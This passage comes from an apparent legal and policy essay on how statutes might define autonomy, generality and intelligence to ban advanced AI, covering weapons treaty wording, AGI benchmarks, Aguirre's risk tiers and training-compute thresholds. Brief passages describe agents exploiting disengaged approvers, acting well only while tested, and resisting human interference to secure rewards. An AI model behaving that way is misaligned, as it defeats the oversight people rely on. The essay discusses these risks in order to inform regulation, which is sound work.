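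The longest attempt to define autonomy in law concerns weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that a drone's remote operator may control all targeting and use of force, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

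In July 2024, government experts' draft definition covered a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage a target" without further human involvement (reproduced in Article 36, *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text*, 2024). In 2025 they argued over whether to add "identify" (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The extra verb could narrow the definition, because a weapon would have to perform all three functions. If an analyst identified a column of tanks and the weapon chose which to hit, a lawyer could argue that the definition didn't cover the weapon.

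The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the verb. It described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can perform all three functions without a human operator intervening in them. It added that a weapon still meets the definition even if a human sets the parameters of the target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair inserted this clause to address the worry about narrowing.

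The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that a weapon's design purpose and primary function don't matter. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by personnel, such as one formation, and a category within which the weapon selects its own targets. In the second case, the weapon is still autonomous. A law on general agents could draw a similar line between telling D to book three named flights and telling it to arrange a year's travel.

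That line is easier to draw for weapons, because a weapon has a few critical functions that drafters can list. D has no such list. It might do harm by sending an email, moving money or editing a file, and most emails are harmless. The weapons text also uses autonomy to define which weapons it covers, but does not ban them all. It prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and deals with human judgement and control in a separate provision. The Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, 2026) describes the definition as "workable and principled" but calls for an additional prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

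Agreement on the definition did not produce a treaty. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the convention's consensus rule allows any state to block a decision.

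The definition is a weaker precedent than the support of 128 states suggests. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the wording was descriptive and did not prejudice future definitions. Even so, Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that campaigners said states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours. If governments bargained that hard over a non-binding text, they would probably reopen the definition when negotiating a binding ban.

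### A human who approves without reading

Suppose an operator makes an AI system pause before every action until an employee clicks "approve". The system proposes 4,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 7.2 seconds for each, and the employee approves them all without reading them. No human is directing the system, even though an employee approved every action.

Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4 and of agents that might exploit a disengaged user to get risky actions approved. They judge that an agent that needs only a user's simple approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn money alone.

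ControlAI's bill is inconsistent about an employee who clicks to approve an AI system's plans without reading them. Under clause 5(4)(a), this approval is perfunctory, so the system acts independently. Under clause 6(3), however, a system lacks material autonomy if a natural person approved its plans before each material stage, even if that person never read them. A laboratory could therefore automate its AI research and avoid a finding of material autonomy by employing someone to click. The drafters could close this gap by requiring meaningful approval in both clauses.

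A prosecutor would then have to prove that approval was not meaningful. Logs would record how long the employee took over each decision and how many proposals she rejected. A low rejection rate proves little, though, because a careful reviewer of a good agent would also reject few proposals. An inspector could learn more by inserting harmful proposals and counting how many the reviewer rejects, as airport security does when it inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

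As another solution, the December 2025 weapons draft suggests limiting what a weapon can do between human decisions by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A statute could similarly cap the money an agent may spend, the accounts it may open or the hours it may run before a person has to authorise more. Inspectors can check such limits without judging anyone's attention. The limits would also allow for the possibility that someone who reads a one-page plan and approves it once may control an agent better than someone who clicks "approve" 4,000 times.

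### One model sold as two products

Suppose a company trains one model and sells it both as a chat subscription and as an agent. Whether the company has built something autonomous depends on whether autonomy is a property of the model or of its deployment.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a property of the deployment. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. A new tool, such as a browser, can invalidate the certificate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise note that one model's profile "may vary hugely" with its environment and scaffold.

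On this view C is lawful and D is not, as a ban on agents requires, but a ban on development would prohibit very little. When the company finishes training, the weights are not yet either autonomous or non-autonomous, and the offence begins only when someone operates or supplies D. Developers often train models for agentic work by letting them use tools and rewarding success, so a law that covered internal use could cover such training. But a developer who trained only on text and sold only C could still make the model as capable as it liked, and a customer could add the scaffold.

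The alternative is to define autonomy as something a model is capable of, as ControlAI's bill and the weapons text do for systems. "Capable" then needs its own definition. It could mean capable as the system now runs, as its maker supplied it (including functions that are switched off), or after modification. A drone with autonomous targeting software installed but disabled is capable in the second sense, while a drone without that software is capable only in the third. C is like the drone without the software. The weapons text refers to an integrated combination of components, so it seems to require that the components be present. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the third sense but counts only easy modifications, so it may cover C.

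If C is covered, a prohibition can apply from the moment of training, before anyone can copy or misuse the model. But the company also loses its chat product. Nearly any sufficiently capable general model can run in a scaffold, so the autonomy requirement then excludes very little, and the definition has to rely mostly on generality and intelligence to limit what it covers.

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell offer a third possibility, which is to look at what the developer designed the system to do. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that makes plans and prefers whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal best over a long period. They are mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. A capable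 enough agent of this kind would have reason to secure its future rewards by preventing people from interfering with it.

"Regulating advanced artificial agents" questions whether testing would reveal that a long-term planning agent is dangerous. An agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over, and a test that it could not tell from reality would give it a real opportunity to do harm. The paper concludes that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. To identify them, regulators would list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources needed to build a planning agent that has them. Developers would report information such as their training objectives and how they collected their data.

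A training objective is easier to inspect than a disposition. In reinforcement learning, developers often choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and train the agent to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t. The agent's effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. A regulator could read γ from the training code, but a step might be a keystroke or a week, so a statute would have to convert steps into time. Developers who reward a language model only for finishing a whole task may not discount at all, and the length of the training tasks would then be the better measure.

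Under this approach, whether the company's two products are banned depends on how it trained the model. If the company rewarded the model for completing long tasks, C and D contain the same long-term planner, and a ban on building it would remove both products. If the company trained the model only to imitate text, the definition might miss both, even though D's scaffold calls the model repeatedly and keeps it working for days. Such a model can still imitate people who plan years ahead if it has learned from human writing. The proposal would also ban F if its planner were capable enough, because the definition concerns how the planner chooses and makes no exception for a proof checker that blocks its actions.

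Still, this approach suits a ban on development best of the three. A developer chooses the training objective and knows what it is, which would help a prosecutor prove the mental element that *McFadden* treated as a safeguard against vagueness. The objective also exists before the model is released or copied. But this approach would not stop a customer from turning an imitation-trained C into D, so a legislature that relied on it would need a second offence for operating a highly capable agent without meaningful control by a natural person.

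## Generality and intelligence, and the test that combines all three

A ban based on autonomy alone would cover B, the driverless taxi, and any trading program that runs unattended. To leave those lawful, a statute also has to refer to generality and intelligence. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which a system is competent. Intelligence is how well it performs cognitive tasks, usually compared with humans. A, the protein-structure predictor, has high intelligence in this sense but almost no generality.

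The two properties are hard to define separately, because "competent" already implies a level of performance. Suppose that a regulator lists n tasks and gives a system the score s_i on task i. The system's breadth at level t is the share of tasks on which it reaches that level:

G(t) = (number of tasks with s_i ≥ t) / n.

A mediocre chat model might have a breadth close to 1 if t means "better than guessing" and close to 0 if t means "as good as a specialist". A law that bans systems at "human level" therefore has to specify whose performance sets t, which tasks are on the list and how large G has to be.

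### Which humans and which tasks

Levels of AGI, a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI performance by percentile. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it, a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale, the general systems of about 2024 were "Emerging", one level below Competent. The same grades apply to narrow systems. For example, the Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso.

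The word "skilled" makes a large difference because most adults cannot translate a Finnish contract into English. A system could therefore match the median adult by producing nothing, while matching the median professional translator would take real ability. Percentiles also require data on human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats Levels of AGI as a first step, finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people and miss parts of human cognition. If an agency tested 100 translators, the 99th percentile would depend on the best one or two, and the agency would need a new sample for every task on its list.

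Morris and colleagues divide breadth into only two classes, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five levels based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. A ban still needs a threshold, but with five levels a legislature can choose where to set it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a "well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from over a century of ability testing. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

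| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, although companies had since released much stronger ones. The definition consists of task descriptions and examples instead of a fixed test, so in principle anyone can grade a new model, and it is harder for a company to raise a model's score by training it on the questions. But two graders can give the same model different total scores, and a court would need a single total to decide whether the model meets the definition.

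The totals also depend on how the domains are divided. Three of the ten concern memory, where GPT-5 is weak. If a legislature merged those three into one and weighted the eight domains equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 65. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile because the total can mislead. For example, they say a system that scored 90 overall but zero for storing long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia.

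### The average or the weakest skill

An average lets strong skills make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then appear general while failing completely in an essential domain. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the weakest score matters. Fourati scores GPT-5 at 58% when p is 1, one point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues now report, but at 0% when p is −1, which is the harmonic mean. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%.

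A legislature's choice of p could decide whether a model is legal. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that improves only in long-term memory storage, from 0% to 30%. On the domain scores in the table, that would raise the ordinary average from 57 to 60 and the harmonic mean from 0 to about 49. A ban that started at 45 would cover both models if it used the ordinary average, but only the successor if it used the harmonic mean.

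Neither measure suits a ban very well. An average could miss a system that is excellent at hacking but very poor at handling images and sound. A rule based on the weakest skill would let a developer evade the ban by removing a skill that hardly affects the danger, such as processing sound. The model would then score zero in that domain but could still break into a bank's computers.

Tools also make generality harder to judge, because developers often compensate for poor long-term memory by giving a model a very long input or a way to search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. That warning is sensible in a study of machine cognition, but a regulator mainly cares what the system can do. If D, the general agent, keeps track of a month's work in its notes file, its model's lack of long-term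 memory makes little difference to the people affected.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits definitions of AGI as tests that somebody would have to adjudicate, identifies a related gap in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The definition leaves out autonomous agency but does not specify whether a system can qualify just by performing well when a person prompts it. If it can, C, the chat model, could pass as easily as D.

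### "Significant generality" in the AI Act

Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The Act doesn't define "significant", though a recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, should qualify. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission relied mainly on training compute, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video. A model that meets both criteria but can only transcribe speech is still not general-purpose.

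The definition would exclude A and almost certainly B. It would include the model that C and D share, and probably F's planner. Whether it included E, the several hundred narrow agents under a coordinator, would depend on whether the agents were built on a general model. The definition suits the Act, which attaches duties such as documentation to the category, but it would make a poor ban because its only skill requirement is the word "competently", which an ordinary chatbot satisfies. It also exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A ban with the same exemption would allow a laboratory to build any model as long as it never released it.

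### A contract that depended on AGI

For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved, so a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

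This short definition includes autonomy, generality and intelligence, but it is hard to apply. It does not specify which humans a system must outperform. The set of economically valuable tasks also changes as AI improves, because work loses much of its market value once a cheap program can do it.

The companies reportedly adopted a profit threshold instead. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, their 2023 agreement provided that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum owed to its earliest investors. Profit can be measured, but deciding whether systems are "able to generate" it requires a forecast. Profit is also a weak sign of generality, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, since the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. Under this test, A could qualify by discovering enough profitable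 drugs, while a laboratory that ran D in secret and sold nothing could dispute that it had built AGI.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to worry about a premature declaration. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration, but the announcement contained no definition of AGI for the panel to apply (Microsoft, 2025).

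The same agreement made the panel's decision less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, compute thresholds would apply.

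The AGI clause is probably no longer in force. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Willison quotes a phrase making these payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and infers that the clause has ended. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the phrase the same way.

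Two companies with excellent lawyers tried a description, a profit figure and a panel before settling on dates and a cap. Dates and a cap were enough because the companies only needed to divide money. A legislature that wants to ban a kind of AI cannot replace the definition with a date, although it could use a panel.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A panel would have had a case to decide in September 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president had said might qualify as AGI. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, agrees that Huang never defined the term but also criticises Marcus. Although Marcus is one of Hendrycks's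 co-authors, he relied in this dispute on ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

The published evidence could not settle the matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It also claims 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments, though that score depends partly on the scaffold. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, compares the number of actions Astra needed on each level with a human baseline. It finds that once frontier AI understands how an environment works, it generally acts about as efficiently as people.

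These results make it hard to deny that Astra is highly intelligent in some domains, but they reveal much less about G, the share of all cognitive tasks at which it reaches a human level. Someone who required competence in every domain on Hendrycks and colleagues' list would also want to know how well Astra stores memories.

A ban would change what people have reason to claim about AGI. Huang sells the chips these models run on, and he benefits if customers believe AGI has arrived. If AGI were illegal, he and OpenAI would have strong reason to adopt Marcus's strictest requirements. The contract created a similar conflict, since an early declaration of AGI would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. Whoever decides whether a system is banned should therefore have no stake in the decision, and the definition should be settled before the system exists.

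### Aguirre's test

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre rejects "human level" as a standard because people differ greatly in ability and any AI will be far above them in some respects and below them in others. He reads AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the most acute risks arise when a system has all three to a high degree.

He defines a strong form of each property and gives examples:

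- Strong autonomy means that a system can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also applies if the system "can easily be made to" do so. Driverless cars and trading bots have it, while GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.
- Strong generality means a wide scope of application, success at tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, and so does MuZero, a program that learns to play games. AlphaFold, driverless cars and image generators do not.
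- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's o3 have it, while GPT-4 and Siri do not.

These thresholds are far below "full" AGI, which Aguirre defines as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He says no human has that kind of intelligence.

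The number of strong properties determines a system's risk tier.

| Tier | Trigger | To train it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits |
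| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan in advance | A safety case that guarantees such a bound, plus requirements such as controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also exceeds a cap on training or inference compute | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Only RT-4 systems are banned outright. A developer that can meet the conditions may build an RT-3 system, although perhaps nobody can yet supply the guarantee that deployment requires.

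The wording of RT-4 is ambiguous. Aguirre applies it to "any model that also exceeds" a compute cap. "Any model" suggests that even a very large weather model would be banned, but "also" suggests that the ban covers only systems already in RT-3. A statute would have to specify which systems it covers.

Alongside the tiers, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not careless. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe, or that it used little compute.

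The six test systems come out as follows, assuming that none exceeds a compute cap.

| Test system | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, protein predictor | No | No | Yes | RT-1 |
| B, driverless taxi | Yes | No | Yes, if it drives as well as an expert | RT-2, otherwise RT-1 |
| C, chat model | Depends on "easily" | Yes | Yes | RT-2 or RT-3 |
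| D, general agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | RT-3 |
| E, narrow agents with a coordinator | Yes | Yes as a whole, no for each agent | Yes | RT-3 as a whole, RT-1 or RT-2 for each agent |
| F, planner behind a proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | RT-3, with its proofs as part of the safety case |

The combined test handles these cases better than any measure of autonomy, generality or intelligence does alone. A and B stay lawful, D needs approval in advance, and F has a way to earn approval. The difficult cases are C, where the outcome depends on one adverb, and E, where it depends on whether a regulator looks at the parts or the whole.

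### Whether danger requires all three

To support combining the three properties, Aguirre notes that only humans currently have them all, and argues that this is why humans are so effective. A machine with all three could replace a person entirely instead of helping with part of a job.

But one person with high autonomy, generality and intelligence is not usually a threat to civilisation. Aguirre's fears also depend on software's ability to run faster than people, copy itself with everything it has learned, and work without tiring. A single copy of D at ordinary human speed might be no more dangerous than a clever employee, but a million fast copies would be. His tiers address speed and number only through the cap on inference compute. A law drafted from the three definitions alone would leave out both, although much of his argument depends on them.

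Some systems are also dangerous without all three properties. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids. They note that some strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI. An AI that designs pathogens could be narrow and leave every action to its user. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

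Despite this concession, his test still works as long as the law treats it as one rule among several. The three properties fit the danger of a system escaping human control, because a system has to act, adapt and outwit people to escape. For pathogens and cyberattacks, a legislature can regulate the particular capability. But a system that lacks one of the three properties is not necessarily safe.

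The definitions would also need to be more precise before a court could use them. Under Aguirre's definition, MuZero counts as strongly general even though it only plays games. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo, a related program, the lowest of their five scores for generality. The results probably differ because Aguirre's definition gives weight to learning new tasks, which MuZero can do and AlphaGo could not. A statute would have to specify how much weight to give that ability.

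A more serious mismatch is that Aguirre measures skill in two different ways. The tiers define strong intelligence by the tasks a system does best, but the liability rules class a system as "weak", and so exempt it from strict liability, if it is below expert level at the tasks "for which it is intended". A model sold for answering customer complaints, which it handles no better than a trainee, could also be expert at hacking. It would then be strongly intelligent under the tiers and weak under the liability rules. The safer rule is to judge a system by the tasks it does best under both.

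Requiring all three properties narrows a ban, which protects harmless products. But it also gives a defendant more ways to avoid liability, because casting doubt on any one property would be enough. A developer might train a general agent to refuse questions about law and medicine, then argue that its scope was limited. Aguirre's liability scheme avoids much of this problem by making the developer prove that a system is weak, narrow or passive. Civil statutes can shift the burden of proof like this, though criminal statutes mostly cannot.

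### One scaffold away from autonomy

The most damaging objection is that a customer could turn C into an agent by adding a scaffold. If the same is true of every general and intelligent model, and Aguirre's "strong autonomy" includes any system that can easily be made autonomous, the three-part test reduces to generality and intelligence, and C moves from RT-2 to RT-3.

*Keep the Future Human* contains much of the evidence for this objection. Aguirre gives a 90% chance that combining current systems with known techniques will bring their agency to human level. He also admits in a footnote that strengthening one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

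One reply is that a scaffold cannot supply competence. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, although people had been putting it in scaffolds since 2023. The likely reason is that it made too many mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability q, and one failure ruins the task, an agent completes a task of k steps with probability

q^k.

As Aguirre points out, an agent needs to be about 97% reliable at each step to finish a 20-step task half the time. Autonomy is therefore an additional requirement for a model like GPT-4. But an agent that is 99.9% reliable at each step could finish a task of about 690 steps half the time, and one that notices and corrects its mistakes can go further. A ban is meant to cover the reliable models, so this reply is weakest for the models that matter most to the law.

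Aguirre suggests that developers could keep models passive by training "myopic" models, which are deliberately poor at planning, or "oracles", which avoid answering questions about what to do. Either would make the third property somewhat useful as a test again, because scaffolds could do less with such models. However, a scaffold can build a long plan by repeatedly asking a myopic model for the next step. Someone with the weights might also train an oracle to answer the questions it avoids. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any removable guardrails from widely available models. Passive design could therefore justify treating C differently only if its developer kept the weights secure and showed that ordinary scaffolds failed to turn the model into an agent.

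Someone could also accept the objection and ask how much it matters. A flat ban would outlaw C. Under Aguirre's tiers, C's developer would instead need approval before training and a much stronger safety case before release. That is a heavy burden, but C takes no actions, so showing that it is safe should be easier than for D, at least if the developer can control what customers attach to it.

Alternatively, the law could apply the three-part test to operating a system and a two-part test, of generality and intelligence, to building one. A company that ran D would be running an autonomous system, so nobody would have to decide how easily C could have become D. Before training, however, a regulator would have to rely on the two properties for which researchers have not agreed on a human baseline, a list of tasks or a way to combine the scores. Aguirre accepts that hard lines are difficult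 to draw here, so he backs up the test with limits on compute.

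## Training compute as the legal line

A limit on training compute avoids most of the arguments about what counts as human-level. A regulator adds up the operations that went into training a model and compares the total with a number in the law. The European Union, California and New York already attach duties to such numbers, and several treaty drafts and bills would use them to stop training altogether. The method's weakness is that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do.

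### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

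For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.008 × 10²⁴.

Two of the treaty drafts ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit this model exceeds by less than 1%. Its developer could comply by training on 20 billion fewer tokens, which would hardly change what the model can do.

An inspector can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 of these chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A developer that reported 10²⁴ operations but had kept the same chips busy for six months would have to explain the difference.

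A statute must still specify which parameters count, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations with the smaller parameter count and 6 × 10²⁵ with the larger. The smaller total is correct because unused parameters add no computation, but a careless official could use the larger and wrongly place the model above a 10²⁵ limit.

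A compute limit also depends on which operations count toward it. Miotti's treaty draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster, so a company could argue that few of its operations count. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

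The law must define which computations count toward a model's total. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes counting everything that could have affected the result, including data preparation, with separate rules for models that developers modify later. It excludes trial models that people discard. This exception is reasonable for honest research, but a developer could lower its total by having an employee, rather than a program, choose among the trials.

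### What each threshold triggers

The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷, a factor of a million, partly because they trigger very different consequences. Sanders and Casar's bill, for example, uses 10²⁵ to decide which systems its temporary pause covers, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence uses a separate definition. Another US bill, S. 2938, starts federal oversight at 10²⁶. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that level as deliberately high, so that it covers only frontier models.

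| Law or proposal | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty draft | 10²¹ FLOP | Developers and users must show that they follow safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use the system |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team's treaty draft | 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the training run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
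| | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training, including any further training of models that predate the treaty |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training |
| | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP (in the Commission's guidelines) | The model normally counts as general-purpose if it can also generate language, images or video; its developer must document it |
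| | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act presumes systemic risk; the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10²⁵ operations, adjusted yearly | Pause on training and modification, and on deploying unreleased systems |
| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ operations | Federal oversight |
| California and New York statutes | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
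| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | The developer must report its compute |
| | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Ban |

Both treaty drafts use the figure 10²⁴, but they would have very different effects. The MIRI draft bans new training and leaves existing models in use. According to its commentary, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit in mid-2025, and it is not feasible to stop people from using those with public weights. Miotti's draft also bans possession and use, so anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek-V3 would possess a prohibited system.

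For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft works like a licensing system. The developer must submit its training code and give inspectors access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. The version published by If Anyone Builds It is more lenient because it lets the developer proceed if the international agency has not responded within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs more time.

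The limit on chips is meant to stop people from secretly breaking the training limit. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but about two years to perform 10²⁴. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely reach full speed during training. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one a well-funded university laboratory might own.

The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules, The Standard reports. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times. A government could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant or shorten it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules, depending on its view of AI.

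### The European presumption

The AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations as evidence of something else. Its stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model has if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to qualify, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.
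2. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.
3. The Commission may also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results, level of autonomy and number of users.
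4. After six months, the developer of a designated model may ask the Commission to reconsider, but has to give new reasons.

This procedure combines a rule with a standard, in Kaplow's terms. Most developers can tell from one number whether they have to notify anyone. The right of rebuttal reduces over-inclusion, and the power of designation reduces under-inclusion. This seems sensible for duties such as testing and incident reporting.

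The presumption would be harder to use in a ban on training. Before training, the developer has no model to test, so it could rebut the presumption only with arguments about the design. The developer would have much better evidence after training, but by then the model that the ban was supposed to prevent would already exist.

Designation raises a similar problem, because a criminal court could not fairly punish a developer for training a model that was below the threshold at the time and that the government designated a year later. The government could still order the developer to stop using the model or to keep its weights secure. A ban might therefore use the compute threshold to define the training offence, and designation to control models that the threshold misses.

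### The case for compute

Compute's main advantage over the other criteria is that a developer knows it in advance. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says it would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. A developer has to plan how much compute it will use, because it must reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months. Knowing this in advance gives the developer the kind of fair notice that the *Johnson* decision required, and it would help a prosecutor show that the developer knew it was breaking the law.

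Large-scale training is also difficult to hide. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Aguirre points out that the chips could also help with enforcement, for example by ceasing to work after a licensed number of operations or by producing a signed record of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

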